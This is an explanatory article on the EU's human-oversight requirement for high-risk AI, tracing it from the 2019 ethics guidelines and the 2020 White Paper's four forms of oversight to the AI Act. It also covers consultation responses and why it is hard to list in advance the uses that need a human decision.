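# Human oversight of high-risk AI in the EU: what the 2020 White Paper asked for, and how far it can be specified in advance

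## What is human oversight, and where did the EU's requirement come from?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements that let people understand, check, correct or stop an AI system. In the European Union it is a legal requirement for AI uses that the law calls high-risk, though the duty will not apply before December 2027. The requirement grew out of the *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed that high-risk AI should always involve people, with the type and degree of their involvement depending on the use. The law that followed is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act.

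Suppose someone loses their job, applies for unemployment benefit and is refused. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance describes set-ups that involve people at different points. In one, software works out whether the applicant qualifies, for how long and for how much, then sends a recommendation to a case handler, so a person is involved before any refusal. In another, the software generates the eligibility decision itself from the application and external databases, so a person might become involved only if the applicant objects. In a third, software searches applications for signs of fraud, and a case handler takes over those it flags.

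A person can also exercise oversight at two points the applicant doesn't see. An official could monitor refusals as they accumulate and suspend the system if refusals for one group of applicants suddenly doubled. Before the system was in use, someone at the agency chose software for the job and could have decided against it.

According to *Recital 58*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, such cases are serious because people who claim benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview adds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a particular result, so it can be hard to tell whether an applicant suffered an unfair disadvantage.

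Under *Article 3* of the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. Here a software company would be the provider and the benefits agency would be the deployer, but an agency that built its own system and ran it under its own name would be both. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies for the system in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

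A system's legal class depends on that purpose. Systems classed as high-risk must meet mandatory requirements, including human oversight. Software meant to evaluate who is eligible for public benefits is high-risk, even if it rarely makes mistakes. According to the European Commission, software that only works out which office should handle the file falls outside the benefits category. The fraud-flagging system is high-risk even though a person decides whether there was fraud, because a flag alone can bring delay, suspension or further scrutiny.

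Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. For example, a case handler who has seen the software get several hundred claims right may sign the next refusal without opening the file. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), who examine the term's legal consequences, point out that the AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of it.

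### Three modes of oversight

Much of the EU's vocabulary for oversight dates from April 2019. The European Commission had asked its High-Level Expert Group on AI, drawn from a wide range of interested parties, to write ethics guidelines. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The summary on the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page lists seven requirements, beginning with "human agency and oversight", and names three approaches to oversight. A policy communication the Commission issued the same day, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), also defines these approaches.

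*Human-in-the-loop* means human intervention in every decision cycle of the system. At the benefits agency, a handler would look at each claim before anything happened to it. The definition includes a warning that such intervention "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". It gives no reasons, but an emergency brake, for example, would be useless if it had to wait for approval.

*Human-on-the-loop* means a person can intervene during the system's design and monitor it in operation. This would cover both the specialist who helps set the eligibility thresholds and the official who later watches the refusal rate.

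*Human-in-command*, the widest of the three, is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it in a given situation. The person in command, who seems more likely to be the head of the agency than a case handler, can decide not to use the system at all, set how much discretion the staff keep, and make sure that somebody can override a decision.

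An agency could adopt all three at once, and the boundaries between them are unclear. Overriding a single refusal falls under human-in-command, but the person who does it may well be the handler in the loop. Design work and live monitoring share one label, but different people do them at different times, and often in different organisations, since the provider designs the system and the deployer monitors it.

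Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the terminology "vexingly ambiguous" and propose replacing the spatial image with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop, and works as a gate, if no decision can come out until they act, as when a refusal needs a handler's signature. The person is on the loop, and works as a switch, if the decision comes out anyway but they could have prevented or changed it, as when a refusal letter goes out on Friday unless a supervisor stops it. These two arrangements are one step apart on an established scale of automation levels, yet the person's role differs in kind.

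The answer also depends on which decision is meant. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. The same driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route, and can influence emergency braking only by adjusting its settings beforehand.

This test is clearer than the 2019 definitions, and it shows how little the labels guarantee. A mandatory signature counts as a gate, however routine it has become. The label "human in the loop" describes the person's position in the process but doesn't establish whether they read the file. As Baum and Laux put it, people also need the capacities, information and authority to make their position effective.

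The expert group treated oversight as one safeguard among several. Its principle, which the European Commission repeated, was that the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance must be, other things being equal. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, read this as meaning that intensive testing can compensate for a lack of supervision. An agency that let software refuse claims with no handler involved would then need to run more trials on old claims with known answers, audit the system more often, and set tighter rules about who may alter it. The degree of supervision needed also depends on the stakes. The Commission's example was that an application suggesting an unsuitable book is much less dangerous than one misdiagnosing a cancer, and could be supervised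 less stringently.

This is sensible as a general direction, but it doesn't specify how much testing would replace one case handler. Testing also works best on the kinds of cases the testers thought of. The tests are likely to have missed an applicant with wages from three countries and a gap in the records, who would benefit most from an attentive handler.

### Why have a person there at all?

The most familiar reason for human oversight is to catch errors. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has applied the law's other requirements. In the White Paper, the Commission conceded that people also make mistakes and hold biases, but it worried that the same bias in an AI system could affect many more people, without the social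 controls that govern human behaviour.

A second reason is respect for the person affected. Someone whose livelihood is at stake may reasonably want a human to have considered the case, even if the result would have been the same. Recital 58 lists human dignity among the rights that decisions about benefits can infringe. Griesel and Matschak report that the Commission, in a 2021 review of its AI plans, held that AI should never act as a stand-alone decision-maker in law enforcement, migration and asylum, and that a human should always make the final decision. They mention no exception for very accurate systems, so the Commission seems to have been concerned with more than error rates.

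People also want to be able to contest a decision. In the White Paper, the European Commission wrote that citizens "fear being left powerless" when defending their rights against algorithmic decisions, and that such decisions may be hard to understand and to challenge effectively. EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. The refused applicant needs to reach somebody who can hear the objection and has the power to change the result.

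Finally, somebody should answer for the outcome. The 2019 guidelines cover this under a separate requirement, accountability, which also includes redress. The expert group evidently did not think that having a person oversee the system would by itself make anyone responsible for the outcome.

These aims can conflict. If the software is right more often than the handlers on routine claims, letting them overrule it freely could add errors, even though it gives applicants a hearing. Or if one handler must sign several hundred refusals a day, the agency can put a name on each letter, but few mistakes are found and the handler answers for decisions that he or she had no real chance to examine.

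An objection procedure lets applicants contest a refusal, but it helps only those who use it, and some people with good claims will give up. A check before every decision would protect them too, but everyone would wait longer, including applicants with no other income. The official who watches the totals never meets an applicant, but may notice that refusals are rising for one nationality, which a handler working file by file could easily miss.

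The choice of oversight mode therefore depends on which aim matters most in each use. The idea that testing can make up for weak oversight is plausible when the aim is to avoid errors, but much less so for the other aims, because testing does not give an applicant a hearing.

### From voluntary guidelines to law

The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018. Griesel and Matschak note that the words "human oversight" do not appear in it, though it already contained the idea that people should be able to retrace how a system reached a decision. The expert group's guidelines followed in April 2019, the White Paper in February 2020 and the Commission's proposal for a law in April 2021. The AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, and entered into force on 1 August. The European Union's *Regulation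 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the high-risk duties among other changes.

Of these documents, only the AI Act and its amendment are binding law. In a White Paper, the European Commission sets out ideas for legislation and invites comment. Griesel and Matschak class the White Paper, the strategy and the guidelines as soft law. The Commission said in 2019 that the guidelines were non-binding and created no new legal obligations.

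The guidelines came with a checklist, which more than 350 organisations tested in the second half of 2019. Their feedback did much to move the EU from guidelines to a legal requirement. A key finding, which the European Commission reported in the White Paper, was that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements, but in many economic sectors no legislation specifically covered transparency, traceability or human oversight. An agency or company in one of those sectors could ignore the guidelines on these points without breaking any rule written to cover them.

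The Commission had commercial motives too. It considered lack of trust a main factor holding back the use of AI, and expected a clear legal framework to build trust and speed up adoption. It also feared that separate national schemes would fragment the EU's internal market. Malta had introduced voluntary certification for AI, Denmark had a prototype data ethics seal, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission was calling for five levels of regulation, from no rules to a complete ban. The Commission therefore put human oversight on the legislative agenda both to protect people such as the refused applicant and to make them more willing to accept AI.

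## What did the 2020 White Paper ask for?

Roughly the first third of the European Commission's White Paper covers research funding, skills and help for smaller firms. The proposals on oversight come later, in a chapter on a possible legal framework. The new duties would in principle apply only to high-risk AI, so the Commission first had to explain which uses counted as high-risk. The White Paper does not cover military AI.

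### Which uses would be high-risk

The European Commission proposed two criteria for high-risk AI, and an application had to meet both. The first was that it be used in a sector where significant risks could be expected, given what usually goes on there. The future law would list these sectors. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, and a footnote suggested which parts: asylum, migration, border controls, the judiciary, social security and employment services.

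The second criterion was that the application's use within that sector was likely to cause significant risks. The Commission wrote that healthcare might well be on the list, but that a flaw in a hospital's appointment scheduling system would normally not pose risks serious enough to justify legislation. A flaw in software that looks for tumours in scans presumably would. The qualifier "normally" is sensible, because a scheduling system could also determine how long a patient with a suspected tumour waits.

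The Commission suggested judging the risk of a use by its impact on the people and companies affected. Its examples were uses with legal or similarly significant effects on someone's rights, uses that could cause death, injury or significant damage, and uses whose effects people cannot reasonably avoid. Software that refuses unemployment benefit would qualify, because social security was among the suggested areas, a refusal has legal effect, and the applicant can't take the claim to another agency.

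Because an application had to meet every criterion, one outside the listed sectors would not be subject to the new duties even if it did serious harm. One of the Commission's examples of human oversight involves a refused credit card application, but its example sectors do not include banking. The Commission could still have added finance to the list, but a card issuer in 2020 could not have known from the White Paper whether the proposal covered it.

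The Commission also proposed that, in exceptional cases, a use of AI would be high-risk whatever the sector. One of its two examples was AI used for recruitment or in situations affecting workers' rights, which would always count because of its significance for individuals and because EU law protects equality in employment. A supermarket chain that used AI to sort job applications would therefore have to comply, even though retail was not one of the White Paper's example sectors.

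The other example was remote biometric identification, along with "other intrusive surveillance technologies". Remote biometric identification means establishing who several people are, at a distance and continuously in a public space, by checking their faces or other bodily features against a database. The Commission distinguished this from authentication, such as an airport gate checking whether a traveller is who they claim to be.

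These were illustrations, and the Commission added that it could consider further applications affecting consumer rights. So although the list of sectors was closed, the exceptions to it were open-ended. The Commission also didn't say who would judge whether a particular use was risky enough, which weakens its claim that the two criteria would provide legal certainty. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published 14 months later with the proposal for a law, concluded instead that broad sectors were of little help in identifying specific high-risk uses.

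An application that was not high-risk would remain subject to existing law. Its developer or deployer could also choose to follow the new requirements, or a similar set, and receive a quality label. Once they used the label, the requirements would be binding.

### Oversight among the six requirements

The European Commission proposed six kinds of requirements for high-risk applications: training data, record and data keeping, information for users and others, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and rules for particular applications such as remote biometric identification.

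Several of these would affect how well anyone could oversee a system. Deployers would receive clear information about its purpose and limitations, the conditions in which it works as intended, and its expected accuracy. A case handler at the benefits agency who knew that the software was unreliable on foreign earnings would know which files to open first. Records of the programming and the training data would help people trace how a doubtful decision was reached. The Commission also wanted outcomes to be reproducible, so that a reviewer who ran the same claim again would get the same answer.

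The Commission wrote in the White Paper that human oversight helps ensure that an AI system does not undermine human autonomy or cause other adverse effects, and that trustworthy AI is possible only with "an appropriate involvement by human beings" in high-risk applications. The appropriate involvement would depend in particular on the system's intended use and on how that use could affect citizens and legal entities, such as companies.

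Much the same considerations would already have determined whether the application was high-risk, which is a yes-or-no question. They would also have to determine the choice among quite different oversight arrangements, but the Commission gave no scale for making it. It also did not repeat the principle from the 2019 guidelines that weaker oversight calls for more testing and stricter governance. The words "in particular" leave room for other factors, such as the system's speed or whether anyone can reverse its decisions, but the Commission named none.

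Existing rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, would continue to apply. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS 2020), who advises the EU institutions on data protection, welcomed the Commission's approach to oversight and considered that it went further than Article 22. The Commission's example of a driverless car, which it used twice, supports that reading, because a car that brakes too late may injure someone without any decision about them of the kind Article 22 covers.

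### Four forms of oversight

The European Commission described four forms that human oversight could take, with an example of each. They differ mainly in when the person acts, and so in how much can go wrong before then.

*Review before effect* means that an AI system's output does not take effect until a person has reviewed and validated it. The Commission's example was that only a human may reject an application for social security benefits. The reviewer can change the software's result before a refusal letter is sent. The harm the applicant can suffer before the review is delay.

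The example doesn't quite match the description. To take the decision, a handler has to form a view of the claim, which is more than validating a refusal the software has prepared. The example also mentions only rejections, so an agency could follow it by letting the software grant claims on its own and sending every proposed refusal to a handler. That would protect applicants from wrongful refusals and speed up approvals, but some people might receive money they were not entitled to and have to repay it later.

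Under *review after effect*, the output takes effect immediately and a person can intervene later. The Commission's example was a credit card application, which an AI system may reject as long as human review is possible afterwards. The reviewer can reverse the refusal, but by then the applicant may have missed a payment or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

The description, in which human intervention "is ensured", again differs from the example, in which it "must be possible". The White Paper seems to permit a card issuer either to review every refusal within a week or to review only those that applicants contest.

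The Commission did not explain why a human should review benefit refusals beforehand but credit card refusals afterwards. Judging by its two factors, the reason may be that losing a basic income is usually worse than going without a card for a few weeks, and that a card applicant can try another bank. This is plausible for most people, but less convincing for someone whom several banks refuse on the basis of similar software.

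*Live monitoring with a stop* means that a person watches the system while it runs and can intervene in real time or switch it off. The Commission gave the example of a driverless car with a stop button or procedure for when a human determines that the car is not operating safely. The person can't undo anything that has already happened. If they need two seconds to notice a problem and press the button, a car going 50 kilometres an hour will travel about 28 metres before it starts to brake. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance in the fast lane of a motorway. The Commission didn't specify whether the person would be a passenger or an operator in a control room, although they would see different things and react at different speeds.

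*Built-in limits* are constraints that people impose at the design stage. In the Commission's examples, a driverless car stops operating in certain conditions of low visibility, when its sensors may become less reliable, or keeps a certain distance from the vehicle ahead. The designers can change how the car behaves on every journey, but they can't respond to conditions during a particular one. If the car fails to recognise that the fog is too thick, or meets a danger that the designers didn't foresee, an accident can happen before anyone learns of the problem.

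Calling a built-in limit human oversight is a stretch, since nobody needs to be watching when it takes effect. But the 2019 definitions had already counted intervention during the design stage as a mode of oversight, so the Commission was not inventing a new category. Unlike the other forms, built-in limits work as fast as the machine does and don't depend on anyone's attention. The two car examples complement each other, since limits address the dangers that designers can predict and a stop button addresses some of the rest.

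The Commission did not say whether one form of oversight would be enough or whether some uses would need several, which affects how much the proposal demands. If built-in limits alone could satisfy the requirement, a high-risk system could run for years without anyone reviewing its outputs, and its developer could still claim to comply because people had set those limits.

### A closed list of sectors and an open list of forms

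The European Commission wanted the sectors "specifically and exhaustively listed", with the list reviewed periodically and amended when developments in practice required it. It did not say how often the reviews should take place. It presented the four forms of oversight as options and called them "non-exhaustive". A developer could therefore propose a fifth form, but, exceptions aside, an agency outside the listed sectors would not be subject to the duties until the list was amended.

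The difference makes some sense. Organisations need to know whether a law binds them, and the Commission said the definition of high-risk should be clear and easy for everyone to apply. It wanted to avoid duties so prescriptive that they created a disproportionate burden, especially for small and medium-sized firms. A single form of oversight also would not have suited uses as different as benefits decisions and driverless cars.

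Because the White Paper left the form of oversight open, an organisation could be sure it needed human oversight and still not know what to do. A benefits agency might conclude from the Commission's example that a member of staff must make every decision to refuse a claim. A hospital using software to rank patients for surgery would have no example to follow, and could argue for having a doctor approve each ranking or for checking the results monthly. The Commission was partly postponing the harder decisions. It promised to specify the requirements further so that everyone who had to comply would have a clear benchmark, and suggested that technical standards could help.

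### What the Commission left unsaid

Even an organisation that knew which form of oversight to use would have had little guidance on how to carry it out. The European Commission did not say in the White Paper who should review cases, what training reviewers would need, how long they should have for each case or whether they could overrule the system without asking a superior. It also did not propose any way of showing that oversight works, such as slipping files with known errors into the reviewers' workload and counting how many they catch.

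The Commission proposed that each obligation should fall on whoever is best placed to address the risk. It wrote that developers may be best placed to deal with risks from the development phase but have less control once the system is in use, when the deployer should take over. For oversight, this would presumably mean that the developer builds the stop button and the limits, and the deployer finds and trains the people who review decisions. The Commission didn't set out this division for oversight, and the two tasks depend on each other. For example, a claims handler can't review a claim properly if the developer's screen shows only a score.

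The plans for enforcement have a similar gap. The Commission wanted high-risk systems to be assessed before they reached the market, possibly through testing, inspection or certification. It acknowledged that such an assessment might not suit every requirement, and gave the provision of information as an example. Oversight seems to be another, at least in part. An inspector can check in advance that a car has a stop button, or that the software holds back a refusal until someone signs it, but only later checks could establish whether handlers still read the files after a year. The Commission proposed continued monitoring by national authorities, supported by documentation and, where appropriate, tests, but it did not connect this to the work of human reviewers.

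The Commission's account of where risks come from concentrated on biased data and flawed design. The EDPS wanted the Commission to add risks from the way people use AI, such as automation bias, which could undermine human review of AI outputs before they take effect.

The vagueness of the oversight requirement made it hard to cost. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), who estimated compliance costs for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, didn't know how many existing systems fell short, what kind of oversight would count as meaningful in each use, or whether companies would have to redesign their systems. So they assumed that oversight would require a tenth of an experienced data scientist's working time (€6,400 a year), €500 of extra software, and 27 hours of administrative work and training at €32 an hour. The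 total was €7,764, or between 4% and 5% of the value of a hypothetical €170,000 AI system. They estimated lower costs for training data (€2,763), information (€3,627) and record-keeping (€4,390).

This package might pay for someone to watch for anomalies, but it would cover little review of decisions before they take effect. If a full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year, a tenth of that is 170 hours, enough to spend ten minutes on each of roughly 1,000 refusals. A national benefits agency may well refuse many times that number of claims. The cost of human oversight therefore depends heavily on which form the law requires, and the Commission had left that open.

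### What the consultation found

The public consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020. Citizens, companies, public authorities and others, from inside or outside the EU, could fill in an online questionnaire, and the European Commission received feedback in all EU languages. The questionnaire's three parts covered support for AI development, the options for regulation, and safety and liability. Respondents could choose from suggested answers or write their own ideas in text boxes, as shown in the copy submitted by AmCham EU (2020), which represents American companies in Europe.

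The European Commission's final report, *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020), contains the main results. The online survey received 1,215 contributions, 84% of them from EU member states. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020) gives a higher figure of over 1,250 replies because it includes position papers submitted separately. The percentages generally exclude people who skipped a question. More importantly, respondents chose to take part, so the results reflect the views of interested people and organisations and can't be treated as a survey of the European public.

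Between 83% and 91% of respondents rated each of the six requirements, including human oversight, as important or very important. But respondents who agreed that oversight is important could have had very different arrangements in mind. A bank satisfied with human review on request could have given the same answer as a campaigner who wanted a human to take every decision.

Opinion was more divided on who should have to comply. According to the European Commission, 43% of respondents agreed that new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications, while 31% doubted it. Support for this limit was higher in business and industry than among others, at 55%, and reached 63% among large companies. Among citizens it was 39%. Companies have an interest in a narrow scope, though some may also have thought that wider duties would bring little benefit.

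Only 449 of the 1,215 participants (37%) answered the question on the definition of high-risk, and 59% of them approved of it. That is about 265 supporters, a little over a fifth of all participants. The Commission could fairly report a majority among those who answered, but this is thin support for a definition that all the mandatory duties depended on. Many of the complaints in the position papers were also about that definition.

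Renda and colleagues analysed 408 of these papers and found that stakeholders mentioned human oversight more than any other requirement, 109 times against 97 for training data and 66 for robustness and accuracy. A mention could be favourable or critical. At least 23% of all the papers broadly agreed with the Commission's approach to the requirements, at least 12% broadly disagreed, and more than half did not discuss them.

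Some respondents objected that human oversight could do harm where a system has to react very fast, as when a car avoids an accident or software trades shares in fractions of a second. They also argued that continuous human involvement could make cheap services expensive, and that intervention could sometimes make outputs less accurate. The objection about speed is a good argument against requiring human review before an output takes effect, but a much weaker one against limits built into the system. The objection about accuracy applies to any form of oversight in which a person can change the result, and whether it is justified depends on how well the reviewers do their job.

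## Why is it hard to list in advance the uses that need a human?

A law on AI could contain two lists. The first, a high-risk list, is the only one the European Commission proposed in the White Paper. The second, a human-decision list, would name the uses in which a person has to make or approve each decision before it takes effect.

The list of high-risk uses can't be the same as the list of uses that need human approval. Driverless cars belong on any high-risk list, but a car can't wait for approval before it brakes. A benefits refusal can wait a few days for a case handler, so it could sensibly go on both lists.

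In *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, the academics Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) supported the Commission's criteria for high-risk uses and also recommended that it specify which areas would require which form of oversight. Digital rights groups wanted a list of bans as well. Access Now's June 2020 statement, *Trust and excellence*, includes red lines against indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public spaces and against predictive policing, where adding a human reviewer would not make the use acceptable.

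One of Access Now's proposed bans belongs on a list of uses that need a human decision. It would forbid using AI "to solely determine" access to essential public services such as social security. An agency could comply by having a case handler make the decision, but it might also try having someone sign whatever the software produced. Belfield and colleagues described a related trick, the "puppet problem", in which companies may put people inside a system to get round rules written for AI.

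Confusing the list of high-risk uses with the list of uses that need a human can make a law circular. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), which represents technology companies, wanted the extent of human oversight to count when a firm assesses how risky a use is, since an application's danger can depend on its safeguards. That is true, but suppose benefits decisions left the high-risk list because a caseworker reviews every refusal. The law would no longer require the caseworker, the agency could remove them, and the use would be high-risk again. Belfield and colleagues argued that the degree of human control should affect whether a particular system passes its assessment, not whether the use is high-risk. That seems right for a list fixed in law.

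### Google's red lines

In January 2019, a year before the White Paper, Google suggested in its policy paper *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* that governments "may wish to identify red-line areas where human involvement is deemed imperative". Its two examples, chosen on ethical grounds, were legal judgments of criminality and certain life-altering decisions about medical treatment. It was firmer about criminal trials, saying that nobody should ever delegate the final decision on guilt or punishment to an AI system, even one that could reduce bias.

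The medical example is much less clear. "Certain" decisions would presumably include whether to amputate a leg, but the choice between two blood pressure tablets may also change a patient's life years later. Google left the boundary to regulators, urging them to agree with civil society, sector by sector, on the characteristics of cases in which society will want a human to make the final decision, however accurate the AI is.

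To help with those cases, Google suggested four questions:

- Does the decision materially affect someone's life? Examples include credit, housing, education and medical treatment. Handing such decisions entirely to machines, or even appearing to, may be an affront to human dignity.
- Does it take away something the person already has? If software recommends reducing an existing customer's service, Google advised a human review before anything happens, where feasible.
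- Can the person contest it? People tend to worry less about the process if they can get a meaningful human review.
- Does it touch human rights or the foundations of society, in the local context? In a close election, for instance, officials often recount the votes by hand.

Google did not say how to weigh these factors, and they can conflict. A refused loan may change someone's life, which favours having a person decide, but the applicant may be able to contest the refusal, which favours letting the software decide first. Google also warned that making every decision in these areas by hand would be inefficient and keep people waiting too long.

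Even an agreed list of uses that need a human would have to specify what the person does. Google sketched separate scales from 0 to 3 for how well the operator understands the system, how much input they can give it, and how much control they have over it. On the control scale, an operator at level 0 has no control, at level 1 can choose whether to use the system, at level 2 can also reject its output, and at level 3 can set limits on what it does. Three scales of four levels allow 64 combinations. A rule that required only "human involvement" in benefit refusals would permit a clerk who understood the software perfectly but could not overrule it.

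Google had a commercial interest in keeping the list short. Its *Responding to the European Commission’s AI white paper* (2020) described AI as an important part of the company's business. Rappler reported that Google's 45-page submission to the Commission also asked for a narrower definition of AI "to avoid over-regulation". The 2019 paper said that self-regulation and co-regulation, in which companies and public bodies share the work, would be enough in the vast majority of cases. This doesn't make the four questions bad, but it is a reason to look closely when Google argues that a duty is impractical or belongs to somebody else.

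### Risk follows the use

Face recognition can check that a police officer is who they claim to be, or search a crowd for suspects. Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, a later policy paper, uses these two examples to show that one tool in one sector can carry very different risks. If the software at a police station fails to recognise an officer, the officer can show a badge. If a crowd search wrongly matches one innocent person in a thousand, it will flag about 50 people in a stadium of 50,000, and the police may stop some of them.

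The example is a good argument against listing tools or sectors but a weaker one against listing uses, because a law can name a use such as "searching a crowd for suspects". The White Paper already distinguished remote identification from checking a claimed identity.

A sector list also misses harmful systems in sectors that aren't on it. AlgorithmWatch's *Our response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (2020) names VioGén, which forecasts gender-based violence, and Ghostwriter, which detects exam fraud. Their errors could leave a woman without protection or end a student's degree. Neither policing nor education was among the Commission's example sectors. The Commission could have added both, as Belfield and colleagues recommended for policing, but the police also use AI for low-risk tasks such as sorting email. The EDPS proposed treating the sector only as a sign that an assessment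 is necessary, rather than as a condition that a use must meet.

Industry, academics and civil society largely agreed on this point. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the assessment to centre on the use. Schaake, Appel and colleagues (2020), a group at Stanford University, also argued in *Input on the European Commission White Paper “On Artificial Intelligence”* for judging risk in the context of each use, including its data and the other AI systems around it.

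But risk can still vary within a named use. *The EU Commission’s White Paper on AI*, from the Irish think tank IIEA, gives the example of a cosmetics delivery that sends the wrong product to a customer with a rare skin allergy. The danger comes from the customer's allergy, which a description of the use would not reveal. Hardly anyone would want to put cosmetics deliveries on a high-risk list for that reason, so any workable list has to leave some rare harms to ordinary product law.

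Rare catastrophes are harder to justify leaving out. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre then at the University of Oxford, objected that the White Paper's wording covered only risks that were expected to occur. An accident caused by AI in a nuclear power plant might be very unlikely but still serious enough to justify the new duties. Google suggested a grid combining five levels of severity with five of likelihood, so that a use could qualify as high-risk if it might do catastrophic harm very rarely or minor harm very often. A list could name nuclear plants, but only if someone thought of them when writing it.

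Risk also depends on how many people a system affects, which a description of its use doesn't include. Belfield and colleagues gave the example of social media recommendation systems, which may not be high-risk with thousands of users but may pose serious risks to society with tens of millions. A threshold for the number of users would deal with this fairly well, though people would argue about how to count them.

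### One credit decision, several forms of oversight

Once a use is on the high-risk list, someone still has to choose the form of oversight. The White Paper's example for credit was a refused card application, which software may handle if a human can review the decision afterwards. Later review may no longer be the right form of oversight if the amount, the chance of reversing the decision or the applicant's alternatives change.

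| What the lender's software does | What matters | Oversight that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a card with a €500 limit to someone who has other offers | The sum is small, and the bank can reverse the refusal next week | Review after effect, if the applicant asks |
| Refuses the same card to someone whom every bank turns down using similar software | The sum is small, but there is no alternative | Review after effect, in every case |
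| Refuses a €250,000 mortgage two days before the buyer must sign | The sum is large, and a later reversal won't bring back the house | Review before effect, within a day |
| Halves an existing customer's overdraft the day before the rent is due | The customer has already planned around the money | Review before effect |

People could reasonably disagree with some of these answers. A bank might object that reviewing every refusal in the second row would cost more than the bank earns from such small cards. But a single entry reading "credit: review after effect" would bring the review too late for the mortgage applicant, and "credit: review before effect" would delay millions of card applications for little benefit.

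A more detailed list is possible, but with only two levels each for amount, reversibility and alternatives, it would need eight entries for consumer credit alone. It would also rely on facts the lender may not have. The lender knows how much the applicant wants to borrow, but may not know that four other banks have refused or that the seller has another buyer waiting. Often these facts come out only when a person reviews the case, so the lender can't always use them to decide which cases a person should review.

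How soon a review must happen also depends on the use. Belfield and colleagues wanted a reasonable time limit for any human review after a decision. A right to review within 30 days would be adequate for most people who want a card but useless to the mortgage applicant.

YouTube, which Google owns, combines two forms of oversight within what a legislator might well list as one use. Google said in 2019 that YouTube's software automatically blocks exact copies of videos the company has already found to break its rules, while people evaluate new material because AI makes many errors when context matters. Between July and September 2018, YouTube removed 7.8 million videos, 81% of which AI flagged first. A law requiring a person to approve every removal would have made staff judge the same video again each time somebody uploaded it.

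For similar reasons, DIGITALEUROPE opposed a single list of countermeasures for all high-risk uses. A system that works less well for some ethnic groups might need a minimum accuracy for each group, whereas the problem with software that predicts collisions on a production line is physical safety. The objection to prescribing identical measures is sound, but a law could still require each firm to have a suitable measure and show that it works.

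### When involving a person does harm

A list that requires human approval for too many decisions can also cause injuries. In its later paper, Google told regulators to be wary of relying too much on human oversight, and gave delayed automatic safety overrides as the extreme case. If a faulty power line must be disconnected within a fraction of a second, waiting for an engineer's approval could damage equipment or hurt someone. Google has an interest in avoiding costly reviews, but Belfield and colleagues, who wanted strict regulation, also warned that a simplistic human-in-the-loop approach might be dangerous in transport and energy.

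A stop button isn't always safe. In 2019 Google pointed out that switching off an AI monitoring system without a credible replacement could cause accidents. It proposed that organisations plan a backup and have a clear approval process for switching off that includes consulting the people affected. An approval process suits a planned shutdown, but in an emergency it could delay a stop that needs to be immediate.

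Human review can also reduce privacy. If software reads patients' messages to a counselling service, human review means strangers read some of them too. This is a reason to limit what reviewers can see, but it is rarely enough to rule out human review. If software denies someone benefits, for example, they would probably want an official to read their file.

Reviewers can also lack the expertise to improve on the system, or be more biased than it is. Google thought prior review sensible for critical medical diagnoses that aren't urgent, where a specialist has time to examine the scan. An administrator who overruled the same software would probably do harm. The objection is therefore about the choice of reviewer. Google's paper recommends that reviewers be thoroughly trained and deeply understand the system's capabilities and limits, and the law could require both.

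A more basic problem is that a list of uses that need a human may create only the appearance of checking. Google said that in many instances it is "a fallacy" to believe that a person provides a fail-safe. Organisations seldom have the resources to check every output, so they check those with low confidence scores and miss the mistakes the system makes with high confidence. Google suggested hiding the system's recommendation until reviewers have reached their own view, giving them a quota of outputs to query, or paying them for errors they find. Belfield and colleagues suggested having people check a random sample, which would include some of the high-confidence mistakes. They also feared that without such measures the overseer would be there only to take the blame after an accident.

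The IIEA noted that strict requirements for human involvement could reduce the safety benefits of AI, and wanted the Commission to clarify the trade-off. The list of uses that need a human decision should therefore be much shorter than the list of high-risk uses. Listing energy as high-risk does no damage if operators can choose a suitable form of oversight, but requiring a person to approve every action in the sector could cause blackouts.

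### Systems with no single use

A list of uses assumes that each system has a particular use, but the same general-purpose chatbot can write birthday poems and rank job applicants. Its developer may not have had either task specifically in mind, yet ranking applicants would be high-risk under the White Paper's exception for recruitment.

Google argued that the organisation using a multi-purpose component should assess its risks and make any disclosures, because only that organisation knows the context. It compared suppliers to a brickmaker, who can't predict every building the bricks will be used for. In Google's view, a supplier's main duty would be to make sure that its terms of sale don't prevent customers from meeting their own duties. Google would benefit from this arrangement because it sells such components, including software that detects faces and objects.

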